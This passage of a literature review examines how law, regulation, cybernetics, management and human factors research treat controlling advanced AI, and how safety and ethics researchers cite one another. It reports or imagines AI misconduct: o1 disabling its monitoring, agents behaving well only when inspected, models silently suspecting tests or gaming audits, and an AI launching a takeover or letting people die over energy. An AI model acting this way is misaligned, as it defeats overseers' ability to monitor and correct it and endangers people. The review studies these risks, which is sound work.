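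It argues that very few systems would be in that position. The AI would have to win with few losses, and before people could destroy the things it wanted. Humans could deliberately increase those losses, for example with an emergency mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over. This might deter an AI that needed the chips. But people could also trigger the mechanism by mistake, and an AI planning an attack would try to disable it first.

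A more serious worry is that rights could make an AI rich enough to become unbeatable. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst rights postpone the conflict, although they admit that a later conflict could be much more destructive. Their reply depends on the prediction that the AI would otherwise attack. If its owners could have controlled it without giving it rights, giving it money and legal protection creates a new danger.

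They would therefore attach duties to the rights. An AI might have to report how it uses computing power, and the law could forbid it to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve itself without human oversight. Courts would set penalties by how much a breach helped the AI gain power, because the breach may not have harmed anyone yet. These penalties could work because an AI with property has something to lose. But regulators would have to discover the breach while the AI is still weak enough to punish.

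### When humans have little left to sell

Trade between humans and AGIs would keep the peace only as long as humans have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that a party can gain by buying a service even if it could do the work better itself. Their example is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it. In the same way, an AGI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers. Its robots could do the job better, but running them would take chips that it could use to find primes.

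This works if the AI is short of chips rather than energy, because people don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy. Suppose a technician's work saves the AI 20 kilowatt-hours a day, but the technician's food, heating and transport use 100. An AI that was short of energy and could take control of the supply would gain 80 kilowatt-hours a day by letting the technician die. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this problem, and reply that a very capable AI might end its energy shortage by building fusion reactors.

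It might, but then it could run short of something else that people need, such as land. Comparative advantage implies that two parties can gain from trade, but not that the weaker one will earn enough to live on. Horses could still do useful work after farmers bought tractors, but farmers stopped keeping most of their horses once the feed cost more than the work was worth. This seems to be the weakest part of the argument, because rights would stop protecting people when they most needed protection.

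### Would humans keep their side of the bargain?

An AI would also have to trust human courts to enforce its contracts and human legislatures not to repeal its rights. Salib and Goldstein expect people to keep the arrangement because they profit from it. They note that US courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies, which cannot vote, and that few governments tax such companies so heavily that their rights become worthless.

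A footnote in the article gives a good counterexample. The Portuguese Inquisition confiscated the property of rich merchants of Jewish descent. This hurt trade, even for merchants who were not targets, and the king and nobility could do little to stop it. Similarly, the people who gain from seizing an AI's property may not be the ones who gain from trading with it. Treating "humans" as a single player hides this problem. The AI side may not be a single player either, and the article leaves open how the law should tell one AI from another, which a court would have to do to determine which of a million copies owed a debt.

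There is some evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found that about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. But all this evidence concerns groups of humans, none of which could copy itself or do every job better than the others.

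Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights as soon as AI systems can benefit from using them. Humans would lose some profit by sharing the gains with systems too weak to demand a share, so the grant would be a believable sign that humans meant to cooperate. If an AI attempted a takeover anyway, Salib and Goldstein expect people to unite and withdraw the rights. That may be too optimistic, because by then AI systems might own companies that hospitals and power stations relied on.

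### Making developers pay for near misses

Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, looks at the incentives of the companies that build AI. Weil's *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review*, proposes using tort law to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Weil starts with strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its AGI causes however careful it was, as a company that blasts rock with dynamite does. Someone who sues for negligence must normally show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, but with AGI there may be no known precaution that it should have taken. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to look for better precautions, or to delay a release if it can't find any.

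Strict liability alone does not work if the harm is greater than the developer can pay. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and its new model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people. If the law values each life at $10 million, the damage is $100 trillion and the expected harm is $1 billion. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss in court is only $5 million. It will not spend $200 million on a safeguard that would remove the risk, even though the safeguard is worth $1 billion to society.

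Weil's solution is punitive damages for near misses, cases in which an AI system does limited harm but could easily have done far more. Suppose the same fault has a 10% chance of causing a near miss with $50 million of damage. If the court adds $10 billion to the compensation, the developer's expected cost rises by $1 billion, which equals the expected harm from a disaster, so the safeguard now saves the developer money.

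American courts would have to change their practice, because they generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the compensation. For a near miss that did $50 million of damage, nine times the compensation would be $450 million, far less than the $10 billion needed. Salib and Goldstein cite a related proposal by Weil for greater compensation when AI causes deaths, which would at least raise the amount being multiplied.

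The method also requires near misses to be much more common than disasters, at least 200 times as common in this example. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000, the expected harm would be $100 billion, and the court would have to add $1 trillion for each near miss, twice what the developer is worth. A misaligned AGI that behaved well until it was sure of winning might cause no near misses at all. Developers would also have a reason to prevent visible incidents without fixing the underlying fault, much as Anthropic did by accident when it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like its own tests.

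Compulsory insurance is meant for developers too small to pay the damages they might owe. A start-up worth $20 million can ignore the threat of a $10 billion award because it would go bankrupt after losing $20 million. If the law required it to insure against the full award before releasing its model, an insurer would charge for the risk in advance. With a 10% chance of a near miss, the premium would be at least $1 billion. The start-up could not release the model until it had convinced an insurer that the risk was far lower, and the insurer would want to inspect the model. But insurers have no data on past AGI accidents to help them set a price, and they could not pay a $100 trillion claim either.

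Liability can give a company with assets, in a country with working courts, a strong reason to be careful. It has little effect on criminals, people who release models anonymously, or governments. An executive who believes a rival is about to build AGI anyway may decide that a lawsuit is the smaller danger. After a catastrophe that destroyed the courts, nobody could sue, the same problem that ruled out a peace contract between humans and AI.

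### Regulating a problem that nobody can define

Regulators can act before any harm occurs, but they first have to decide what they are regulating. In *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, Doker (2025) argues that AGI is a "wicked problem". The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced this term in 1973 for social problems with no agreed definition, no clear point at which they are solved and no decisive test of a proposed solution.

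AGI fits this description well, since people disagree about what it is and which values it should follow. In the Moral Machine, a large international experiment, people's views about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash varied a great deal between countries. It may also take years to find out whether a policy has worked. An AGI that allocated healthcare might raise efficiency at first and only later turn out to be neglecting some groups of patients.

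Doker mainly criticizes the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which treats AI mostly as a product with an intended purpose. The Act requires that people be able to stop high-risk systems, which Doker considers too optimistic for AGI because it might resist. When testers told OpenAI's o1 model to pursue a goal at all costs, it tried to disable its monitoring in 5% of cases where that monitoring conflicted with the goal. Doker also argues that leaving AGI out of the Act was itself a decision with lasting effects, because other governments may copy the Act.

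This criticism goes a little too far. The Act doesn't mention AGI, but it has special rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and its preamble lists loss of control and self-copying among their possible risks. It identifies these models partly by how much computing power was used to train them. This measure is crude, but it shows that legislators can write a workable rule without defining intelligence.

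Doker recommends flexible rules that regulators keep revising as they learn more. But another feature of wicked problems is that nobody can undo an attempted solution, and if mistakes with AGI are irreversible, regulators cannot learn by trial and error. Doker answers that the best time to experiment is now, in the transition from narrow AI to AGI. This is sound advice, but it helps only if today's systems fail in ways similar to AGI.

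In *Appraising Regulatory Framework Towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Under Digital Humanism*, Cheng and Gong (2024) argue that regulation should put human dignity and safety first. They want to keep AGI's uses within human ethics and rules, and to rebuild the existing regulation of generative AI on that basis by combining law, computer science and moral philosophy. They are also concerned about the few large companies that already have the best models and the data, hardware and money to compete for AGI.

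Few people would reject digital humanism as a principle, and that makes it a weak guide to policy. A humanist might oppose property rights for AI because they would give machines a standing that should belong to people. But Salib and Goldstein defend those rights purely as a way of keeping humans alive, so a humanist who accepted their model ought to support the rights. The two humanists would then disagree about what an AGI is likely to do, which the principle can't settle.

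### Which options have governments adopted?

*Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023) catalogues the measures researchers had proposed by then, including pauses in AI development, licences for developers, safety practices inside laboratories, controls on inputs such as chips, new national institutions, international research centres and treaties.

Governments have since adopted several of the milder proposals. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. In 2025, California passed a law that, according to Salib and Goldstein, requires companies to test whether their frontier systems could give expert help with making weapons of mass destruction. In late 2023, Britain set up a public institute to test advanced models. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in 2024, though its subject is much wider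 than AGI. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips before the review appeared.

The stronger measures have made less progress. No major AI power has ordered a general pause, and no treaty limits how capable an AI system may be. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it. Some measures have also been short-lived. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which called for monitoring the risk that AI systems might copy themselves.

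Most measures that governments have adopted help them find out about dangerous models but give them little power to stop one. The AI Act is a partial exception. It allows the European Commission to require a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market, but this would not affect copies running elsewhere.

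## How do information science, management and human factors research treat control?

A regulator that can identify a dangerous model but cannot stop it has only part of what engineers call a control loop. The loop consists of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, intervening, and then starting again by sensing what the intervention changed. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, and turns the heating on or off.

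The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication that Wiener founded in the 1940s. Factory managers and military planners later adopted versions of it. The idea is useful because each step can fail separately. In the hospital whose AI agent manages supplies, the chief pharmacist may not know that intensive care is short of a sedative, or she may know but trust the agent's forecast over the nurses. An off switch would help only in a third case, where she decides to send more but finds that only the agent can place orders.

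### Twelve disturbances and three responses

A complete control loop can still fail if its controller has too few different responses to match the disturbances it faces. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described this limit in 1956 as the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of possibilities that can be told apart.

Suppose 12 kinds of problem can disrupt a hospital's drug supply, and the supply manager has three responses: change supplier, borrow from another hospital, or ration. Suppose also that the same response to two different problems always leads to different outcomes. The manager must use at least one response for four or more problems, and each of those problems will have a different outcome. So even a perfect manager cannot get fewer than 12 ÷ 3 = 4 kinds of outcome. Getting the same outcome every time would take 12 responses.

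Researchers often measure variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives this formula:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E) is the variety of outcomes, V(D) of disturbances and V(R) of responses. K is the variety a buffer absorbs without anyone having to react. In the example, log₂ 12 − log₂ 3 = 2 bits, which is four outcomes. If spare stock in the basement absorbed one more bit, two outcomes would remain.

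A controller doesn't always need as much variety as the disturbances it faces, though people often quote the law without K, as if it did. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of a bacterium, which can only speed up or slow down its random movements but usually finds food and escapes poisons in a complicated environment. *The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls the law a "limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as a general truth may miss effective kinds of control.

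An off switch is an example of what they might miss. Switching a machine off has much the same result whatever the machine was doing, so one response can deal with a thousand disturbances for as long as the switch works. The assumption that made the hospital's manager need 12 responses does not hold for an off switch.

This weakens Yampolskiy's argument from Ashby's law that people cannot control advanced AI. Overseers can reduce the variety they face, for instance by letting the hospital's agent buy only from five approved suppliers, so they do not need a separate reply to everything a superintelligence could think of. But the agent can then do less when all five suppliers run out.

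### Setting goals and reaching them

Chin and colleagues ask whether people can still get what they care about, such as a reliable supply of food, whereas most writers on loss of control ask whether people can constrain an AI system. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving the goal must not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise. Winning the lottery doesn't count as control either, because the winner could not have done it reliably.

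On this account, a hospital needs four things to be in control of its drug supply:

- It can set goals, and change them when circumstances change.
- It has a working control loop.
- It has requisite variety in what it *will* do as well as in what it *could* do. An emergency fund that nobody may spend does not count.
- The goals of its departments, staff and machines fit its own goals well enough.

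AI can damage any of these without seeking power, because people and organisations that rely on it can become less able to manage without it. Chin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had practised fractions with an AI assistant solved 57% of the test problems after losing access to it, compared with 73% for people who never had the assistant. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. It shrank its workforce, later admitted that it had gone too far, and started hiring again.

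AI can also increase the variety of disturbances people face. Fake evidence is now easy to make but still hard for a court to check. An online archive of research papers stopped accepting computer science surveys and position papers that had not already passed peer review, because AI had made poor ones so easy to produce. The archive's moderators could no longer keep up, even though no machine had taken control of it.

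Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose control, even if no AI gains the control they lose. They also stress that any discussion of control must specify who controls what. If a delivery driver steals a truck full of parcels, for example, the company loses control of the truck to the driver.

The conclusion follows partly from the broad definition. If being unable to do fractions counts as losing some control, then a pocket calculator can cause that loss. Someone worried about human extinction could fairly reply that this is a different problem with the same name, but the two are connected, because lost skills are one reason people may be unable to use an off switch safely.

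The definition does not require people to control AI systems. If a friendly superintelligence helped people reach whatever goals they set, they would seem to be in control by this definition. Sparrow would still call them unfree, because the superintelligence could stop helping at any time. Chin and colleagues could answer that people cannot *reliably* achieve a goal if something else can block it at will, which would bring their position quite close to Sparrow's.

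The framework also helps explain why a capable agent is hard to supervise. When a company gives its drivers more discretion, they can handle more surprises but also have more ways to work against the company. Chin and colleagues call this a trade-off between variety and alignment. The trade-off would be especially severe for an AGI, which would be useful largely because it could handle situations nobody had planned for.

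### Who can steer, and who has to answer?

Organisations also have to decide who answers for a system's mistakes. In *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, a theory paper accepted by the *Academy of Management Review*, Grote, Parker and Crowston argue that the people who answer for an AI system's results should be those who can affect them.

In this theory, people control a system if they understand what it is doing, can predict what it will do and can influence it. They are accountable if they have to justify their conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, such as an employer or a court. Control enables people to prevent harm, and accountability gives them a reason to. For example, if a pharmacist takes all the blame for an agent she cannot influence, she lacks the means to prevent harm, and the developer who could correct the agent has less reason to do so.

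AI separates control from accountability partly because even developers find learning systems hard to understand. After Google's image software labelled Black people as gorillas, the company reportedly just blocked the category. Outsiders could not tell whether its engineers were unable to find a better solution or lacked the resources to look for one.

Development and use also overlap. A system may learn from data its users produce, and then change as they use it. When the hospital's agent learns to predict need from past orders, its mistakes come partly from the developer's design and partly from the staff's habits. Data suppliers and cloud companies may also have contributed to those mistakes.

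Grote and colleagues therefore assign control and accountability according to how far a system adapts by itself:

| System | Who can control the results | Who should answer for them |
|---|---|---|
| Simple program, or a model with few parameters | Users, if they can understand it and make the final decision | Users |
| Complex model that stops learning before use | Developers in part, by limiting how people use it; users at best in part | Developers |
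| Deep neural network that keeps learning | Developers in part, by testing and monitoring it within set limits | Developers, or their senior managers if developers cannot control how it works |

Most language models do not fit neatly into the table, because they stop learning before release but even their developers cannot fully predict the models' behavior.

Engineers call the limits on a system's use its operating envelope. For example, a face recognition system trained only on well-lit photographs could return no result for dark ones. Developers can also choose a simpler design. Teams building conversational programs for Amazon's Alexa mostly relied on scripted rules instead of language models because they could keep a script within socially acceptable limits.

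It makes sense to hold senior managers accountable for an AGI that no engineer understands, since they can still decide not to release it. But like the tracing condition, this may only determine who is to blame.

### Negotiation and shared information

Grote and colleagues want developers, users and their managers to negotiate who controls what and who answers for it, and to renegotiate throughout the system's life. They distinguish distributive bargaining, where one side's gain is the other's loss, from integrative negotiation, which looks for gains both can share.

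Suppose the supply agent's mistakes cost $1 million a year, and the hospital and the developer are arguing about who should pay. The developer knows that the agent treats past use as a sign of need, and the nurses know when they are rationing supplies. If each side spent $50,000 a year on sharing what it knows, and the cost of mistakes fell to $200,000, together they would save $700,000 a year, however they divided it. The information would also help to restore control, since neither side could have found the fault alone.

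Grote and colleagues expect such bargains to be more likely when people share information freely, try to understand each other's perspectives and accept accountability as a common norm. In one of their examples, researchers and a public health agency built a Covid contact-tracing tool. After long consultation, they chose a model everyone could understand over a slightly more accurate but much more complex one.

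That is a good result, but the agency and the researchers wanted the same thing. The article also gives less encouraging examples: the US road safety regulator struggled to learn exactly how Tesla's Autopilot worked, and Uber has refused to disclose the algorithms that match drivers with customers. Grote and colleagues hope that powerful companies will share control once they see that cooperation brings better results for everyone. A company that expected to build AGI before its rivals might decide that it would benefit more from keeping control.

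Their six propositions still need testing, and they concentrate on a developer selling to a user organisation. The people a system affects, such as patients or job applicants, have no direct part in these negotiations. If the hospital and the developer could both save money by taking insulin from a clinic abroad, their negotiation would count as integrative even though the result would be disastrous for the clinic.

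### Delegates and stewards

Researchers in information systems, who study how organisations use computing, have started to ask what role AI agents should have there. In *The Pandemic of AI Agents*, a short proposal for the Americas Conference on Information Systems (AMCIS), Islam, Bari and colleagues (2026) argue that people should treat agents as non-human delegates instead of digital personalities. A manager who delegated a purchase to an agent would remain accountable for the purchase.

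The AMCIS proposal would stop managers from blaming the software by making them accountable for their AI agents. But by Grote and colleagues' standard, it could make matters worse if managers cannot understand or influence the agents, because they would be accountable for something they don't control. O'Keefe and colleagues instead want the law to impose duties on the agents themselves.

The second part of the proposal concerns the agent's motives. Agency theory, the usual economic account of delegation, assumes people who act for others may put their own interests first. Stewardship theory describes managers who want their organisation to succeed and so need less supervision. Islam and colleagues argue that AI agents have no self-interest, and that engineers should therefore build them as "Algorithmic Stewards" that serve the common good.

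The premise that AI has no selfish desires gives little reassurance, because the system in the bottle factory has none either. A principal-agent problem requires only that the two parties have different goals. Whether an agent is a good steward depends on whether its training gave it the right goals, which is the alignment problem.

Islam and colleagues propose that each generation of a model audit the next, to keep newer systems faithful. The older model could work at machine speed, and people would have had time to find its faults. But it would be less capable than the model it was checking, and the newer model might learn to pass its audits without being faithful. Suppose each audit has a 5% chance of letting a badly misaligned model through. Over ten generations, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and that model then audits its successor. Alignment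 researchers have tested related ideas, called scalable oversight, with mixed results.

### What information science has studied instead

Information science grew out of library studies and deals with how people store, find and use information. AGI control does not appear to be among its main concerns. In *You Can't Get There From Here*, Humr and Canan (2025) compare seven definitions of the field, the oldest from 1968, and find that only one has an explicit social element. They want information scientists to pay much more attention to AI.

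The harms they list include energy use, disinformation, discrimination, invasion of privacy and the treatment of badly paid workers who label disturbing material. They do not list losing control of a system more capable than its makers. This is one essay about the scope of a field, so it does not show that the field's journals have published nothing on AGI. Finding out would take a systematic search of the journals' archives, including those of the *Journal of the Association for Information Science and Technology* and the *Journal of Documentation*.

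### Human factors methods for AGI

Human factors researchers have addressed AGI much more directly. Salmon's *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems* used Prometheus, a fictional AGI from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, to examine what the field could offer. It considered 15 categories of human factors methods and found that all could contribute to designing an AGI, though some would need extending.

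Many of these methods examine a whole work system, including its people, equipment, rules and purposes, because a fault may lie in how the parts fit together. Perrow's theory of normal accidents starts from a similar observation. In *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022) applied one such method, Work Domain Analysis, to an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft controlled by an AGI.

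A work domain analysis of the hospital's drug supply would start with its purpose, treating patients. The level below would list the values people use to judge success, such as meeting every patient's needs and wasting little. Lower levels would list functions, such as forecasting and ordering, and then the physical objects that make those functions possible, such as drug cabinets and computers. The analyst would link items across the levels and could then ask what would happen if any of them failed.

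This method could have exposed the supply agent's flaw before anyone used the agent. The agent forecasts from recorded use, but the value at stake is meeting patients' needs. An analyst who asked when use and need might differ would soon think of a shortage. The method cannot guarantee that anyone will ask, but analysts are less likely to miss the question than if they relied on a test that measures only waste and late deliveries.

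*Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence* (Salmon, Baber and colleagues, 2023) reports the views of the ten researchers who wrote it. They broadly agreed that AGI could threaten human existence, and recommended that human factors specialists work with AGI developers at every stage of a system's life. Because the researchers were reporting their own views, their agreement does not measure opinion in the field. They also found little evidence that their discipline was influencing AGI development, which is more troubling because its methods work best before the main design decisions are made.

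A research project that Salmon leads at the University of the Sunshine Coast aims to design and test such controls. According to UniSC's *Managing the risks posed by artificial general intelligence*, some controls, such as morals and decision rules, would go into the AGI itself, and others, such as regulation, monitoring and maintenance, would go into the systems around it. Alignment researchers have studied how to give a model good decision rules in much more detail, but they have said less about who maintains it.

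### Tools instead of partners

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist known for research on how people use computers, would avoid part of the problem by changing what developers build. In a 2016 article that Grote and colleagues cite, he argued that faulty, biased or malicious algorithms make independent oversight necessary. His later work recommends building powerful tools instead of autonomous partners, and using audit trails modelled on aircraft flight recorders.

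Shneiderman argues that more automation need not mean less human control. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer still decides what to photograph and when. Similarly, a hospital patient in pain can press a button for more morphine, and the pump automatically blocks any dose that would exceed the limit the doctor set.

This model works well for many uses of AI but is harder to apply to AGI. People want an AGI partly so that they can hand over a month of work without making every decision themselves. If a supply tool required the pharmacist to approve each of its 1,000 daily orders, she would soon approve them without reading them. If it sent her only the five most unusual orders for approval, it would have to decide which five, and would then be acting rather like a partner.

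Audit trails have a different limit. Flight recorders have made flying safer because investigators can use what they learn from one crash to prevent others. An audit trail would be much less useful after an AGI accident that left nobody alive to study it. Its main use would be to record near misses, provided the system could not alter the record.

### When the disturbance is an opponent

Many of these methods come from factories, aircraft and power stations, where disturbances have no purpose. For example, a broken heating system doesn't make a cold night more likely. But an AGI with its own goals might look for weak points in its controls.

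Suppose a controller has a good response to 11 of 12 possible disturbances. If all 12 are equally likely, it copes about 92% of the time. But if an opponent chooses the disturbance and knows which response is missing, the controller fails every time. So an engineer can have excellent data on a controller's past reliability and still know little about how well it would work against an AGI.

The order of moves matters too. In the simple game Ashby used to explain requisite variety, the controller sees each disturbance before choosing a response. But an AGI might act, watch how its overseers react, and act again before they understand its first move. Chin and colleagues leave such game-theoretic situations to later research, which is a large gap in a framework for controlling AI.

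Sensing also becomes unreliable. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, 1% of them harmful, and inspectors check 500 at random. The chance that they miss every harmful decision is below 1%. But if the agent can tell which decisions will be checked and behaves well in those, the inspectors will find nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so.

Management methods carry over to AGI better in one respect, because people in firms also scheme. Accountants make surprise visits, and banks require two signatures for large payments. Surprise visits could work on an AGI if it could not predict them, and the two-signature rule could work if it could not control both signatories. Pay and the threat of dismissal are less likely to carry over.

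Human factors methods apply best to AGI when they limit harm whatever its cause. Spare stock protects patients whether snow delays a delivery or an AGI cancels it, at least until the AGI learns about the stock and plans around it. These methods also suit the many AI systems that, like the hospital's agent, fail without acting strategically.

If a system may act strategically, analysts would have to ask how each safeguard might break and also how the system could defeat it, as security engineers already ask about human intruders. In the hospital, analysts would probably start with the delivery records, because the agent writes them itself.

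## Do the communities read and cite one another?

Alignment researchers could learn from human factors researchers how to analyse a hospital, and could teach them how to test a model for hidden behaviour, but each group has to come across the other's work first.

Two researchers may write a paper together, cite one another, or study the same topic without knowing of each other. The available studies measure different kinds of connection, and communities that are divided in one may not be divided in another.

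Network researchers use "homophily" for the share of links that join members of the same group. In a made-up example, Ana, Ben and Chloe work on AI safety, and Dev, Ella and Femi work on AI ethics. The three safety researchers have all written papers with one another, which makes three links, one for each pair of co-authors. Dev has also written with Ella, Ella with Femi, and Chloe with Dev. Five of the six links join members of the same group, so homophily is 5 ÷ 6, or about 83%.

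That figure is informative only when compared with what chance would give. Six people form 15 possible pairs, six of them within a group, so co-authors drawn at random would give a homophily of 40%. In a large network with two equal groups, chance gives about 50%. If nine researchers in ten worked on safety, chance would give 82%, and a figure of 83% would be no evidence of a divide.

Without Chloe and Dev's joint paper, co-authorship data would show no contact between the groups, even if Chloe cited Dev in everything she wrote.

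### Who writes with whom

The largest study measures co-authorship. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers that appeared between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, most of them on machine learning or language processing. The twelve included AIES and FAccT, two ethics conferences that began in 2018. The researchers kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a trial on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the keywords let through many irrelevant papers, so they used a language model to check the main topic of each matching paper. That left 6,442 papers.

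A paper counted as pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, and as pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers.

Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. Homophily, the share of links joining authors from the same group, was 83.1%. Among safety authors' links, 73.5% went to other safety authors, and among ethics authors' links, 68.2% went to other ethics authors. These three figures are consistent if about 55% of the ends of links belong to safety authors and 45% to ethics authors. Random pairing would then put about 51% of links within a group (0.55² + 0.45²), so links between the groups were about a third as common as they would be by chance.

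The study's figures show what looks like a large gap, but they conflict with its description of how it sorted authors. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaboration among authors who work exclusively on safety or on ethics. By their definition, a pure safety author has written only pure safety papers, and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers. No one in the first group could have written a paper with anyone in the second, because that paper would have to be both pure safety and pure ethics. Yet the figures show many links between the groups. The calculation must have used a looser rule, perhaps sorting authors by whichever list supplied most of their keywords.

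Any rule of that kind builds in some homophily. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and we label each author by the majority of their three papers. Two authors with no joint papers get the same label half the time, but two who wrote one paper together get the same label 62.5% of the time, because the joint paper counts towards both authors' labels.

Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors. This also destroys the effect of shared papers, so the check cannot show how much of the 83.1% comes from that effect. Shuffling the labels of papers would have been a better test. The divide would probably survive, since 83.1% is well above 62.5%, but is likely to be smaller than the comparison with 51% suggests.

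Authors are also less divided than the headline implies. Of the 4,564 with at least two papers, 51% count as mixed, meaning they have used the vocabulary of both fields. If everyone had picked topics at random, the figure would be at least about 59%, so researchers do specialise. Some of the overlap may be accidental, because "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list.

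### How fragile are the bridges?

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on very few people. They looked at the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. In the small example, every such chain passes through Chloe and Dev.

The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of those chains, compared with 86.4% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. The top 1% lie on 58.0% in the real network and 52.9% after shuffling. (In the abstract of the version they published in July 2026, Roytburg and Miller credit 5% of *papers* with more than 85% of the connections.) The chains are concentrated mainly because a few people write many papers with many others, whatever the subject.

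The test of fragility has the same weakness. Removing the 100 best-connected authors cut the share of chains that passed through the top 1% to zero, but it did the same in both randomised networks. Losing those authors would damage this network badly, but it would damage a network with no divide between safety and ethics about as badly.

The share of researcher pairs connected by a short chain is a better sign of separation. Chains of up to five steps connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance. But they connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of a given colleague in ethics. Part of the distance between the fields therefore comes from ethics researchers having few connections to anyone.

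Co-authorship is also a poor measure of contact with philosophy and law, where people often write alone. Sparrow, Nyholm, Luck and Friederich each wrote their articles on control without a co-author. Someone who always writes alone has no links in a co-authorship network, however many alignment papers they have read. The study also left out journals.

### Who refers to whom

Roytburg and Miller avoided citations because it is hard to tell from a citation whether the writer built on the paper or thinks it is nonsense. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, dealt with this by examining how writers in each field discuss the other. They gathered 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and had a language model record whether each one referred to the other field, how seriously it engaged with that field's positions, and how far it combined the two fields'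 concerns.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to the other field. Most of the rest mentioned it only in passing. Overall, 95.4% of papers fell into the category they call disengagement.

| How the paper treats the other field | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it or barely engages | about 96% | about 95% |
| Rejects its way of framing the problem | 1.48% | 0.34% |
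| Sets its concerns alongside the paper's own, without engaging with its positions | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Works on a problem that joins the two | 1.19% | 2.14% |

Safety researchers mention ethics more often than ethics researchers mention safety. An ethics paper is more than four times as likely as a safety paper to reject the other field's framing outright. Some of these ethics papers argue that people who worry about losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Others argue that attention to future threats hides harm that existing systems have already done. Outright rejection is rare on both sides, however. Only 5.5% of the ethics papers that mention safety reject its framing in this way.

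It is hard to judge how bad 95.4% is, because the study has no baseline to compare it with. A paper on bias in face recognition has no particular reason to discuss shutdown switches, and most research in any field does not discuss neighbouring fields. To judge the figure, one would need to know how often this happens between other fields, such as how often computer vision researchers discuss robotics.

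The judgments about depth of engagement are also shaky. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves rated 272 of the papers and compared their ratings with the model's. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is complete agreement), was a mediocre 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their ratings if they found the reasons convincing. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but by then the two sets of ratings were no longer independent. The 75% and 60% figures are probably more reliable than the finer categories, because it is easier to judge whether a paper mentions the other field at all.

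The study may have made the divide look wider than it is by deliberately leaving out work that calls itself "sociotechnical AI safety", which tries to bring social science into safety research. Researchers who do this work are among the most likely to cite both sides.

### AI research used to cite philosophers more

AI research has grown more distant from other disciplines over decades. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traced references between academic fields from 1950 onwards in the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of publications. Early AI researchers cited philosophy, geography and art heavily, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. *evolution of AI*, a summary on co-author Iyad Rahwan's website, adds that AI researchers have come to rely less on psychology and cognitive science.

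Social scientists have not kept up either, as their references to AI research have grown more slowly than the research has. This does not necessarily mean that they lost interest. If the number of AI papers grows tenfold and sociologists' references to them grow fivefold, sociologists cite AI research more than ever, but they cite the average AI paper half as often as before.

Frank and colleagues suggest that this is because AI researchers increasingly publish at specialised conferences instead of in journals, and because companies produce more of the research. In *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, a post about the article, Frank reports that social scientists are less likely to cite AI research by companies, and worries that the social effects of such research could go unnoticed until after its release.

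The article covers all kinds of AI research and predates most current work on language models, so it cannot show how sociologists treat alignment research. But both of its reasons apply even more strongly to alignment. Much alignment research comes from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and some of it appears only on a company's website. A sociologist who relies on journals could easily miss all of it.

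### Shared topics

People who do not cite each other may still work on the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) also sorted the papers by the risks they discuss and the remedies they propose, and found a good deal of overlap.

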